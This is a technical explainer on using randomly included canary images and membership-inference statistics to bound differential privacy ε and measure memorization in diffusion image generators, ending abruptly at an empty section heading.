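# Canary-based differential privacy auditing as a measure of memorization in image generators

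## Canaries, differential privacy and diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by gradually removing noise from a field of random pixels. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E 2. Developers train these models on very large collections of images. Most of the models' output matches no training image, but some does. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the recovery of near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including photographs of individual people and trademarked logos.

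A hospital that wants to release a generator trained on patient scans, or a photographer whose work is in a training set, would want to measure how much the generator copies its training images. One way is to generate many images and count the copies, but the count depends on the number of images generated and the prompts used. It also provides no information about a training image until a copy of it appears.

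Privacy researchers audit a model using examples called canaries. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training set. Those that go in are members, and the rest are non-members. After training, the auditor examines the model and guesses which canaries are members. This is called membership inference. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the result of a computation, and the auditor uses the success rate of the guesses to calculate a lower bound on its main parameter, ε. Whether that bound also measures copying depends on what ε limits and on what a diffusion model does with its training images.

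### How a diffusion model learns and draws

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image x, pick a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, draw a field of Gaussian noise z of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the mixture at step 100 is about 0.95 times the picture plus 0.32 times the noise, and at step 1,000 the picture's factor is below 0.01. The network f receives the mixture and the step number, and its task is to predict the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

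L(x, t, z) = ‖ z − f(xₜ, t) ‖²

averaged over training images, steps and draws of noise. This is the diffusion loss. (Papers usually write the noise as ε; the letter z avoids a clash with the privacy parameter.)

No network could recover the exact noise from one noisy image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that squared error instead favors the mean of all the noise fields that could have produced that image. Predicting the noise also amounts to predicting the clean image, since one can subtract the predicted noise from xₜ and rescale, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two kinds of prediction as mathematically equivalent. A low diffusion loss on an image therefore means that the model can restore it well from a corrupted version. If the model restores it better than comparable images, an auditor has some evidence that it was in the training set. However,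 Nasr and colleagues point out that an image has no single loss. The value depends on the step and the draw of noise, so anyone who uses it as a score has to choose a step and should average over several draws.

To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, from step 1,000 down to step 1. Write βₜ for the small share of noise that step t adds in the forward direction, so that aₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β₁) to (1 − βₜ). Each backward step is then

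xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − aₜ) · f(xₜ, t) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Each denoising step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds back a little fresh noise of size σₜ (none at the last step). Text-to-image models work the same way, but the network also receives an encoding of the prompt.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a stored picture, yet the training objective favors copying. Suppose a network reached the lowest possible loss on a finite training set x₁, …, xₙ. Its best guess at the clean picture behind xₜ would be a weighted average of the training images, with weights proportional to

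exp( −‖xₜ − √aₜ · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − aₜ) )

At high noise the weights spread over many training images. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the closest image, and the sampler produces that image. A perfect minimizer of the loss therefore generates only its training images. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point. Real models generate new pictures because they fall short of that optimum, since they have limited capacity and their developers stop training early enough. The degree to which a model copies therefore varies, and may differ from one training image to the next.

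### Differential privacy for one training image

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, and only indirectly of the model that comes out of it. Let M be a randomized procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra example. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the usual definition: M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

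Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The outcome may be the trained weights or anything computed from them without using the training data again. This includes images sampled from the model, so a privacy guarantee for the training procedure also applies to every image the model generates.

The strength of the guarantee depends mainly on the factor e^ε, which limits how much the presence of one image can change the probability of an outcome. The limit is about 10% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of 22,000 at ε = 10. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, rates values up to 1 as strong protection and values up to 10 as reasonable, and considers a formal guarantee above 10 close to meaningless on its own. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners usually set below one over the number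 of examples. The guide also warns that the protection depends on what is chosen to count as one example. If a person appears in forty photographs, a guarantee for single photographs protects that person much less than the stated ε suggests.

The privacy guarantee also depends on how the two training sets differ. In the definition above, one set has an example that the other lacks, which researchers call add/remove adjacency. Under replace-one adjacency, both sets have the same size, and one example in D is replaced by a different one in D′. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the factor e^ε applies twice. A procedure with parameters ε and δ under add/remove adjacency therefore satisfies replace-one privacy with parameters 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. At ε = 3, the permitted ratio rises from about 20 to about 400.

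That general conversion is often looser than necessary, but the two notions do differ. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained models with differential privacy on data containing either a target record or a substitute for it, then tested whether an observer could tell which of the two the model had seen. With worst-case records, the measured leakage exceeded the ε that standard software reports for add/remove and stayed close to the ε calculated for replacement. Measured leakage also exceeded the add/remove ε when they fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs. For a small network trained from scratch on shopping records, it exceeded the add/remove ε only when they inserted artificial gradients directly into training, not when they used substitute records.

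An auditor of an image generator can toss a coin to decide whether a photograph goes into the training set. Alternatively, the auditor can always include the photograph and randomize a detail, such as the color of a border. The observer then tries to infer that detail, so the add/remove ε is the wrong limit to compare the result with.

The usual way to train a network with a proven ε is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch, computes a separate gradient for every example, and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit to restrict how far one example can move the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise, scaled to the same limit, to the sum of the gradients and updates the weights with the result. Privacy accounting adds up the leakage over all the steps to give an ε for the whole run.

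### From a membership test to a bound on ε

The definition covers every set of outcomes S, so one can choose an S that suits the auditor. Fix one canary and a rule that looks at a trained model and declares the canary a member or a non-member, and let S contain all the models for which the rule declares it a member. If the canary was in the training set, the probability of S is the true positive rate of the rule, TPR. If it was not, the probability of S is the false positive rate, FPR. The definition then reads

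TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and with δ = 0 this rearranges to

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can perform, including tests that nobody has thought of yet. Conversely, an algorithm that limits every such test in this way is differentially private. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a review of the field, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) restate the definition entirely as a constraint on the two error rates of such tests.

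If a rule catches 20% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the ratio of these rates is 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so ε must be at least about 3.0, because a training procedure with a smaller ε could not allow a test that good.

The same rule looks weak when judged by overall accuracy. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it is right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Under pure ε-differential privacy, the accuracy of such guesses cannot exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so an accuracy of 59.5% would by itself show only that ε is at least 0.38. Nearly all the evidence comes from the few confident guesses. Researchers therefore distrust averages and report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, commonly 1% or 0.1%, because a model can leak little about most of its training images and a great deal about a handful.

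The figure of 3.0 assumes that the auditor knows the two rates exactly, but in practice the auditor estimates them from a limited number of trials. Suppose the rule flagged 200 of 1,000 independent trials with the canary and 10 of 1,000 without it. Exact 95% intervals allow a TPR as low as 17.6% and an FPR as high as 1.8%, which lowers the bound to about 2.3. The number of trials also limits how large a bound the audit can establish. Even if the procedure provided no privacy and the rule made no mistakes in those 2,000 trials, the bound would be only about 5.6. The lower bound after this correction is the empirical ε. At 95% confidence, the audit will report a number larger than the true ε at most one time in twenty.

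In the basic version of the method, each independent trial needs its own training run. Pradhan and colleagues used 25,000 simulated runs per estimate for their worst-case records and 2,500 trained models for the classifier. That many runs would be infeasible for a large diffusion model, where a single run can cost millions of dollars. This explains the interest in the method of Steinke and colleagues, who randomize many canaries within one run.

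### Why a proof bounds ε from above and an audit from below

The true ε of a procedure is the largest value of that logarithm over all pairs of neighboring training sets and all tests. A proof has to cover every pair and every test, so unless it contains a mistake, it gives an upper bound on ε. That bound may be too high, since the mathematics often assumes an observer more powerful than any real one, such as one who sees the weights after every step of training. An audit tries a particular training set, particular canaries and a particular rule. The leakage it finds is real, but a better canary or a better rule might find more, so the audit gives a lower bound.

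Annamalai and colleagues distinguish two uses of auditing. The first is to check a claimed guarantee. If the proof gives ε ≤ 4 and the audit returns 5, then, barring a statistical fluke, the proof or the code contains an error. Such errors are common enough to make auditing worthwhile. The review cites manual analyses of the Sparse Vector Technique, a basic building block of private data analysis, which found that most implementations were not differentially private. The second use is to estimate how much a system leaks to a realistic observer, which can be far less than the proof permits.

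An audit can estimate ε even for a training procedure with no proven privacy guarantee. It needs only the procedure, a coin toss for each canary and a score computed from the result. Ordinary training of a diffusion model comes with no ε, but an empirical ε is still meaningful for it, because any claim that the procedure satisfies a smaller ε would be false. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 with no privacy mechanism. With the best choice of step, they identified 71% of members at an FPR of 1%. The formula gives an ε of about 4.3 for those rates. This is a rough estimate, not a certified bound, since it includes no statistical correction and the thousands of guesses share a few training runs.

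A low empirical ε is harder to interpret than a high one, because the procedure may protect its data well or the test may be weak. The choice of canaries therefore matters a great deal. They can be ordinary members of the dataset, held out at random, or artificial records designed to have a strong effect on the model. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which unusual canaries are easier to detect but natural ones better reflect the risk to real data. Some auditors also report a different measure, called exposure. They rank a canary by loss, from lowest to highest, among all the canaries they might have planted, then subtract the base-2 logarithm of its rank from the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. The canary with the lowest loss therefore has the highest exposure.

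### Membership, specific information and copies

Three questions about a training image are easily confused: whether it was in the training set, whether the model's weights hold information specific to it, and whether the model outputs a copy of it. A canary audit directly addresses the first. People who worry about copying mostly care about the third, and the second lies somewhere between them.

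Membership is a fact about the data, and the auditor knows it for a canary because a coin toss decided whether to include it. Duplicates make membership harder to define and test. If an identical photograph stays in the training set, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so a test may fail on an image that the model has learned thoroughly. In the experiment of Nasr and colleagues, the images that best resisted membership inference all had exact duplicates in CIFAR-10, and the researchers call membership ill-defined for these images. Near-duplicates, such as crops or recompressed versions, raise the same difficulty, and there is no clear threshold at which it starts.

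An image can also be in the training set without leaving much of a trace in the model. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a training set in which a few images appeared between 2 and 800 times. The experimenters passed images repeatedly through the trained model at a fixed noise level. Images with eight or more copies were fixed points of this process. Training images that occurred once drifted away, as did images the model had never seen, so the test did not distinguish between them. The 71% detection rate of Nasr and colleagues, on a dataset where most images occur once, suggests that single appearances do leave a trace, though in other models and under a much more sensitive test. What counts as "information specific to an image" therefore depends a good deal on the test used.

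A model can also retain information about a training image without reproducing it. Verma and colleagues describe "latent memorization", in which the model has formed structure around a particular training image but ordinary sampling does not yet produce it. In one model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, at most 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies, but repeated noising and denoising raised the share above 30%.

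Inferring membership from copying is safer than inferring copying from membership. If a model reproduces a canary that the auditor made up at random, the canary was almost certainly in the training set. Copying is much harder to demonstrate than membership, because membership is one bit of information, as Ponomareva and colleagues observe, and a reconstruction usually takes many. The inference is weaker for images that a model might produce anyway, such as a plain logo or a scene with hundreds of near-duplicates, because the output is then little evidence that the model trained on that particular image.

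*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) formally separates two measures for language models. Counterfactual memorization is the average change in a model's score on an example when that example is added to the training set, and extraction is success in obtaining a secret from the model by querying it. The paper constructs one system with high counterfactual memorization from which nobody can extract the secret, and another from which the secret can be extracted in full although no score based on the model's loss on the example detects it. The second system requires someone who controls the training run and intends to deceive, so it does not represent ordinary practice, but it does rule out a general theorem that would convert one measure into the other. The proofs concern text, and for images one must first define what counts as a copy.

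### When an output counts as a copy

Memorization is fairly simple to test for in text, because a passage is a sequence of discrete symbols and researchers can check whether a model reproduces, say, fifty of them in the original order. Exact matching works badly for images. A 512-by-512 color picture consists of 786,432 numbers, and saving it in a compressed format alters a large share of them without visibly changing the picture. A generator that returned a visually perfect copy of a photograph would therefore still fail a test of exact equality on nearly every attempt.

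So researchers set a distance and a threshold. Nasr and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and use the normalized Euclidean distance

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

where n is the number of pixel values. It is the typical difference per value, as a fraction of the full brightness range. In their work on Stable Diffusion an output replicates a training image if the distance is at most 0.15, or about 38 of the 255 brightness levels. If someone obtains the replica without supplying the training image to the model, that is extraction.

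Nasr and colleagues count a generated image as a copy if its distance from a training image falls within a set threshold. Re-encoding a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 moves it by 0.02 on average, and Stable Diffusion's copy of a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz lies 0.031 from the original. When they asked the same model for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an easily recognizable face more than 0.3 from every training image, which does not count as a copy. They call the definition conservative for that reason, since a new and recognizable picture of a person can also do harm. The definition also misses some copies. When they inspected the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye, they found 13 near-copies beyond the 94 that met the threshold. It can also wrongly count simple pictures as copies, because two unrelated photographs of blue sky may be closer together than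 a portrait and its replica.

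## Auditing an image classifier with one training run

In the basic audit, each training run gives one observation about one canary, so an auditor needs hundreds of runs, often thousands, to estimate the two error rates.

In 2021, Malek Esmaeili, Mironov and colleagues proposed the shortcut of putting many canaries in a single training run. All the guesses then concern the same model, so they are not independent and the usual confidence intervals do not apply. One could instead treat the whole batch of canaries as one large change to the training set, but differential privacy permits a factor of e^ε for every example that changes. With 1,000 canaries, the permitted factor would be e^(1000ε), which is far too large for any audit to contradict.

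Steinke and colleagues solved the problem by proving that m independent coin tosses in one run are nearly as informative as m separate runs, provided δ is small. They tested the method on image classifiers, as did most of the researchers who refined it. Annamalai and colleagues mention an exception, an audit of large language models.

### The procedure

1. The auditor chooses m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training set and tails keeps it out. All other training data go in regardless, and the auditor makes no guesses about them.
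2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, whether or not it went in. Members should tend to score higher. For a classifier, one such score is the drop in the model's loss on the canary between the start and the end of training.
4. The auditor guesses "member" for the k₊ canaries with the highest scores and "non-member" for the k₋ canaries with the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
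5. The auditor checks the guesses against the record of the coin tosses and counts the correct ones.

A poor score leads to more wrong guesses and lowers the bound, but it cannot make the bound invalid, so the auditor can use any score.

Abstaining matters because many canaries leave little trace. The rule described earlier, with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, is right 59.5% of the time if the auditor has to guess on every canary, but about 95% of the time if the auditor guesses only on the flagged ones.

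### How many correct guesses differential privacy allows

Suppose first that δ = 0. Before training, the odds on each coin are even. Under ε-differential privacy, the trained model is at most e^ε times as probable under one result of the coin as under the other. By Bayes' rule, a guess about that coin is then right with probability at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit still holds if the auditor already knows how the earlier coins fell, because the definition covers every possible training set. The guesses may depend on one another in complicated ways, but the next one never has a better chance than this, whatever has happened so far. For r = k₊ + k₋ guesses, Steinke and colleagues conclude that

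Pr[at least v correct] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) ≥ v] + a term in δ

The binomial variable here is the number of heads in r tosses of a biased coin. This inequality is tight when δ = 0, because a procedure can attain it by publishing each coin toss truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise.

To turn a count of correct guesses into an empirical ε at 95% confidence, the auditor finds the ε at which the right-hand side equals 5%. A procedure with a smaller ε would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least that many correct guesses.

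Suppose the auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 180 right, again with δ = 0. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which gives an estimate of ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. However, some of the correct guesses may have been luck. At ε = 1.8, the highest permitted success rate is 85.8%, and an auditor with that rate would get 180 or more guesses right about 5% of the time. The audit therefore supports ε ≥ 1.8.

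If all 200 guesses are right, the observed odds of a correct guess are infinite, but the lower bound on ε is only about 4.2. This is because at that ε each guess can be right with probability 98.5%, and 200 correct guesses in a row would then occur about 5% of the time.

### The number of guesses caps the result

When all r guesses are correct, the lower bound on ε is close to ln(r/3). This maximum is 5.8 with 1,000 guesses and 8.1 with 10,000, and an auditor would need about 66,000 correct guesses to establish ε ≥ 10. An audit with 200 perfect guesses cannot distinguish a procedure whose ε is 5 from one whose ε is 50. An empirical ε near the maximum therefore mostly reflects the size of the audit, and a model that leaks heavily will reach it.

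The cap is even more restrictive when a model leaks a lot about very few images. If a generator has memorized ten of the canaries perfectly and reveals nothing about the others, the auditor can make ten certain guesses, but ten correct guesses out of ten support only ε ≥ 1.05. Additional guesses would be coin flips and would lower the bound.

The auditor has to balance accuracy against the number of guesses. Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 canaries, each with a score of +1 if it was included and −1 if it was excluded, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The exact ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best audit made 1,510 guesses, got 1,439 right, and gave a lower bound of 2.675. Chance had more influence on the count when the auditor made fewer guesses, but making more meant guessing on less clear scores.

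Some of that shortfall comes from the term in δ, which never exceeds 2mδ and is often much smaller. For 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, it lowers the bound for 200 perfect guesses only from 4.2 to 4.1. With 100,000 canaries, its effect on the bound is much larger. The proof has to allow for a contrived procedure that behaves well in 95% of runs but reveals extra information about many canaries at once in the other 5%. Real training probably does not fail like this, but Steinke and colleagues found no general way to rule it out.

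### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. The pool of 50,000 examples included 5,000 canaries. The auditor could see the weights after every training step (white-box access) and insert artificial gradients directly into training.

Each canary was a "Dirac" gradient, which is zero except at one randomly chosen weight, and no two canaries shared a weight. The auditor scored each canary by adding up how far the model moved in the canary's direction over the whole run.

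For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The bounds at ε = 4 and ε = 8 are less than half the proven values, but each took one training run, and earlier methods could not produce any valid bound from a single run.

The 95% confidence level is somewhat overstated because Steinke and colleagues tried several values of k₊ and k₋ and reported the highest bound, which makes it more likely that chance inflated the result. They acknowledge this and suggest choosing these numbers of guesses on separate data. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues asked which values Steinke and colleagues had tried and were told some values between 10 and 1,000 (*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, 2025).

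Black-box audits are much weaker. The auditor can only add real images to the training set and examine the finished model. Steinke and colleagues used ordinary test images and images with deliberately wrong labels as canaries. Extra training data sharply reduced the bounds, though it had made no difference in the white-box audit. Using more canaries did not reliably improve the bounds. A small number provided too little evidence, while the network perhaps lacked the capacity to memorize a large number.

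Liu and colleagues ran the same black-box audit on a larger scale, with 5,000 canaries and 45,000 other images. The average bound over five runs was 0.16. A difficult photograph can have a high loss even if it was in the training set, so raw loss reflects difficulty as well as membership. To correct for this, they trained a second network on held-out images to predict the range of scores an image would receive if the classifier had not been trained on it. The auditor then ranked the canaries by how unusual their actual scores were compared with these predictions. This raised the average bound to 0.21, still below the 0.7 from the white-box audit of a model with a proven ε of 1.

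An audit can also produce a low bound because a defense filtered out many of the canaries. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a one-run audit of CIFAR-10 with 500 mislabeled canaries, in which a defense filtered out about 75% of them and the measured ε fell substantially. Such a drop is weak evidence that the model would protect an ordinary, correctly labeled photograph any better, since the filter may let that photograph through.

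### Interference between canaries

Better scores and more canaries would not close the whole gap. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) shows how well a one-run audit can do with the best possible guesses. It starts with three toy procedures that provide no differential privacy, so their true ε is infinite, yet a one-run audit does little better than chance on them.

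One procedure publishes a single randomly chosen record. This exposes that record completely, but the auditor learns nothing about the others, and one certain guess is not enough evidence of the leak. Another procedure publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will usually reveal nothing, and the auditor's expected accuracy is at most 1/2 + p/2.

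The last toy procedure takes one bit per person and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every bit except one can work out the missing bit with certainty, and differential privacy protects against such an observer. The one-run auditor has randomized all the bits and knows none of them, so the published answer does not help in guessing any of them. This problem is called interference. The effects of the canaries mix, and the auditor cannot isolate one without knowing the others. Keinan and colleagues identify interference as the key barrier to one-run auditing.

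The bound provably approaches the true ε only if the number of canaries that leak close to the worst-case amount grows without limit as the total number of canaries grows. Procedures that process each record separately meet this condition, but training a neural network generally mixes records, because each step sums the gradients of a whole batch.

Dirac gradients avoid the mixing by giving every canary its own weight, but this limits the number of canaries to the number of weights. Keinan and colleagues found that a little interference can be worth accepting. Suppose two canaries share a weight and the auditor sees only their total. If the total is 0 or 2, the auditor knows how both coins landed. If it is 1, the auditor knows neither result and can abstain.

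In a simulation of DP-SGD with 1,000 weights and a proven ε of 2, the average bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight. The auditor made 100 guesses in both cases. Beyond a certain number of canaries per weight, the interference outweighed the benefit.

An adaptive version of the audit reduces the problem further. After each guess, the auditor learns the true result of that coin flip and can subtract the canary's effect before guessing the next one. Keinan and colleagues prove the bound remains valid. In a simplified simulation with a single training step, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per weight, while the adaptive one kept improving. They have not yet tried it on a realistic training run.

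An auditor who can only add images cannot use Dirac gradients. The auditor can instead optimize the images, as *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) do, but one-run audits with both kinds of canary still gave bounds near zero at a proven ε of 1.

### Guessing which of K candidates went in

The include-or-exclude game gives the auditor at most one bit per canary. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, generalize the game. The auditor prepares m sets of K candidates and picks one candidate from each set at random to go into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which candidate was picked from each set, or abstains. For K = 2, this is a variant that Steinke and colleagues proposed to keep the size of the training set fixed.

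A random guess is now right with probability 1/K. With δ = 0, the Bayes argument from above limits an informed guess to

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

Correct guesses are therefore stronger evidence, and the cap rises by ln(K − 1). With K = 100, a perfect score on 200 sets supports ε ≥ 8.8, compared with at most 4.2 in the simple game. Each set adds only one image to the training data, but the auditor has to compute K scores per set.

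The ε in this formula is the replace-one kind, so the auditor has to convert it before comparing it with an add/remove guarantee.

A larger K helps only if the model distinguishes the candidates well. Liu et al. compared the methods of Steinke et al. and Mahloujifar et al. in black-box experiments and found that neither was consistently better.

### Getting more out of the same run

Mahloujifar and colleagues changed the statistics as well as the game. For every δ there is a smallest ε that holds for a procedure, and these pairs form its f-DP curve. A single pair (ε, δ) describes only one point on that curve. The term in δ weakens the original audit because the proof uses one point to limit events of every size. Mahloujifar and colleagues test whole curves instead. For example, they assume that the procedure behaves like adding Gaussian noise, find the most private curve of that type that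 is consistent with the number of correct guesses, and read off ε at the chosen δ.

In idealized simulations of Gaussian noise with 100,000 canaries, this brought the bound much closer to the true ε. The bound rose from 2.61 to 3.61 when the true ε was 4.37, and from 4.99 to 8.16 when it was 9.99. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) also uses the whole curve. It models each coin as a bit sent through the training procedure, which acts as a noisy channel, and reports tighter bounds from fewer observations.

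All of these audits reduce each score to a guess and throw away the rest. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores. In white-box DP-SGD, a canary's score is a sum over thousands of steps, and each step contributes fresh Gaussian noise and, if the canary is in the batch, a signal of known size. Such a sum is very nearly Gaussian. For T steps, a probability q that a given example is in the batch, a clipping limit C and noise of standard deviation σ, the scores (after division by √T) have

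mean 0 and variance σ² for non-members

mean √T · q · C and variance σ² + q(1 − q)C² for members

With the settings of the CIFAR-10 experiment (T = 2,500, q = 0.0819, C = 1 and σ = 2.62), the two means are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. Guesses on every canary would be right only about 78% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 1.3. Two Gaussians that far apart have a much larger ε, because the ratio of their densities keeps growing toward the tails. The auditor estimates the two means and variances from the scores, allows for sampling error, and calculates ε from the formula for a pair of Gaussians.

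At a proven ε of 8, this gave a bound of 6.65. Agrawal and colleagues obtained 3.33 with the original binomial audit and 4.70 with the f-DP audit of Mahloujifar and colleagues. Agrawal's team then added three errors to DP-SGD, all modeled on documented failures. With any of these errors, the software would still report ε = 8.

| DP-SGD implementation | True ε | Binomial audit | f-DP audit | Gaussian audit |
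|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit detects an error if its bound exceeds 8. The Gaussian audit detected all three errors, the f-DP audit two, and the binomial audit none. The true ε nearly triples between the first two rows, from 8 to 22, but the binomial bound rises by only 2.2.

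The improvement depends on assuming that the scores remain Gaussian in tails that the auditor has hardly observed, whereas the binomial theorem holds for any training procedure and any score. To support this extrapolation, Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the error of the Gaussian approximation is about three orders of magnitude below δ. Real non-member scores matched their prediction except in the extreme tails, where there were few samples. The assumption is well founded for DP-SGD because the algorithm itself adds Gaussian noise. Ordinary training of an image generator adds no such noise to the gradients, so the result of applying the same formula there would depend mostly on the assumption.

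### What must change for a generator

The models audited in these experiments are classifiers, which output a label and cannot output a copy of a training image. The binomial theorem does not depend on the model outputting labels, so it applies equally to a diffusion model, but the score, the canaries and the kind of access all need rethinking.

The natural score to replace a classifier's loss is the diffusion loss, averaged over several draws of noise, preferably the same draws for every canary. Trying many noise levels and reporting the best result would inflate the bound in the same way as trying many values of k₊ and k₋. The loss also depends on how hard an image is to restore. A diffusion model can easily restore a photograph of clear sky whether or not it trained on that photograph. Candidate sets help if the K candidates that the auditor compares within each set are about equally difficult.

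The classifier canaries do not transfer well to image generators. A mislabeled image cannot serve as a canary for a generator trained without labels, though a text-to-image model could be given an image with the wrong caption. An auditor could insert Dirac gradients into the training of a diffusion model to check whether its DP-SGD code is correct. But a Dirac gradient does not come from any image the generator could copy, so the resulting ε would be little evidence of whether the model copies photographs. An auditor studying copying needs canaries that are images.

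The strongest bounds above required the weights from every training step, which normally only the developer has. An outsider may have only the final weights, which are enough to compute the diffusion loss, or may only be able to request images. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the bounds will be much lower with only the final weights, at least for models trained with DP-SGD.

Generators without privacy protection may leak enough to make up for this. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues identified 71% of members at an FPR of 1%. If a one-run audit with 1,000 canaries matched those rates, it would flag about 355 members and 5 non-members, and 355 correct guesses out of 360 support ε ≥ 3.5. Matching those rates would be difficult, since Carlini and colleagues trained 16 models and a one-run auditor has only one. Even if all 360 guesses were correct, the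 lower bound on ε would be only 4.8.

Finally, the coin flip has to determine whether the model sees the image at all. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) calls this random assignment the key statistical assumption behind such audits, and proposes a method that works without it. Near-duplicates undermine the assignment because the auditor may wrongly guess "member" when a crop of an excluded canary is still in the training set. The lower bound remains valid, but it falls, even though the model may have memorized the picture perfectly.

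## Noise images as canaries in a small diffusion model

An image of pure static avoids the problem of near-duplicates, because if it is left out of the training set, no image in the set closely resembles it. When each of an image's 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors) is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the distance ℓ between two such images is nearly always within 0.02 of 0.41. That is far above the 0.15 at which Nasr and colleagues count a Stable Diffusion output as a copy.

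Nasr and colleagues tried noise canaries in a short experiment. Their membership tests had required many extra models, and they wanted a check that needs only one. They generated a pool of uniform noise images and planted some in the training data of a small diffusion model, with different numbers of copies. After training, they compared the diffusion loss on the planted images with the loss on the pool images they had left out.

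They summarized the comparison as exposure and reported the maximum for each number of copies. Exposure could not exceed 10, and some canaries reached that limit after only two insertions. Exposure did not rise steadily with the number of copies, perhaps because some canaries are harder to memorize than others. The researchers also doubted that random noise makes the most effective canaries for diffusion models. They do not report how many canaries they planted, the size of the pool or the noise level at which they measured the loss, but the limit of 10 implies a pool of about 1,024 images.

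### Exposure

The measure comes from work on language models by Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. (Nicholas Carlini also worked on the diffusion paper.) They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then ranked the sentence by probability among all the versions with other nine-digit numbers. If R is the set of candidates and rank 1 is the most probable, then

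exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

The formula compares how many guesses it takes to find the planted candidate with and without access to the model. Without the model, trying candidates in random order takes about |R|/2 guesses. With the model, trying them from most to least probable takes as many guesses as the planted candidate's rank. The base-2 logarithm of the first number divided by the second is the exposure minus 1. Carlini and colleagues left out the subtraction of 1 so that the measure never falls below zero.

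When 1,024 noise images are ranked from lowest diffusion loss to highest, rank 1 has an exposure of 10, rank 2 has 9, rank 32 has 5 and rank 512 has 1. The upper half of the exposure scale, from 5 to 10, therefore covers only the first 32 ranks, or about 3% of the pool.

The exposure scale also depends on the size of the pool. The nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates, for an exposure of about 30. With the same model, it would have scored only 10 against 1,024 candidates. At 256 brightness levels per value, identifying one noise image among all possible ones takes 24,576 bits, but at most ten of them can be measured with a pool of 1,024. A canary that the model fits only slightly better than the other candidates may therefore get the same score as one it has memorized exactly.

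Carlini and colleagues avoided this ceiling by fitting a skewed version of the normal distribution to the candidates' scores and using its tail to estimate how many would beat the planted one. This estimate has no upper limit, so it can distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. The method might suit noise images, since the loss averages over thousands of unrelated values and should be close to normally distributed across the pool. However, if a canary were far ahead of the pool, the auditor would have to extrapolate well beyond what 1,024 losses can confirm.

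### What two insertions amount to

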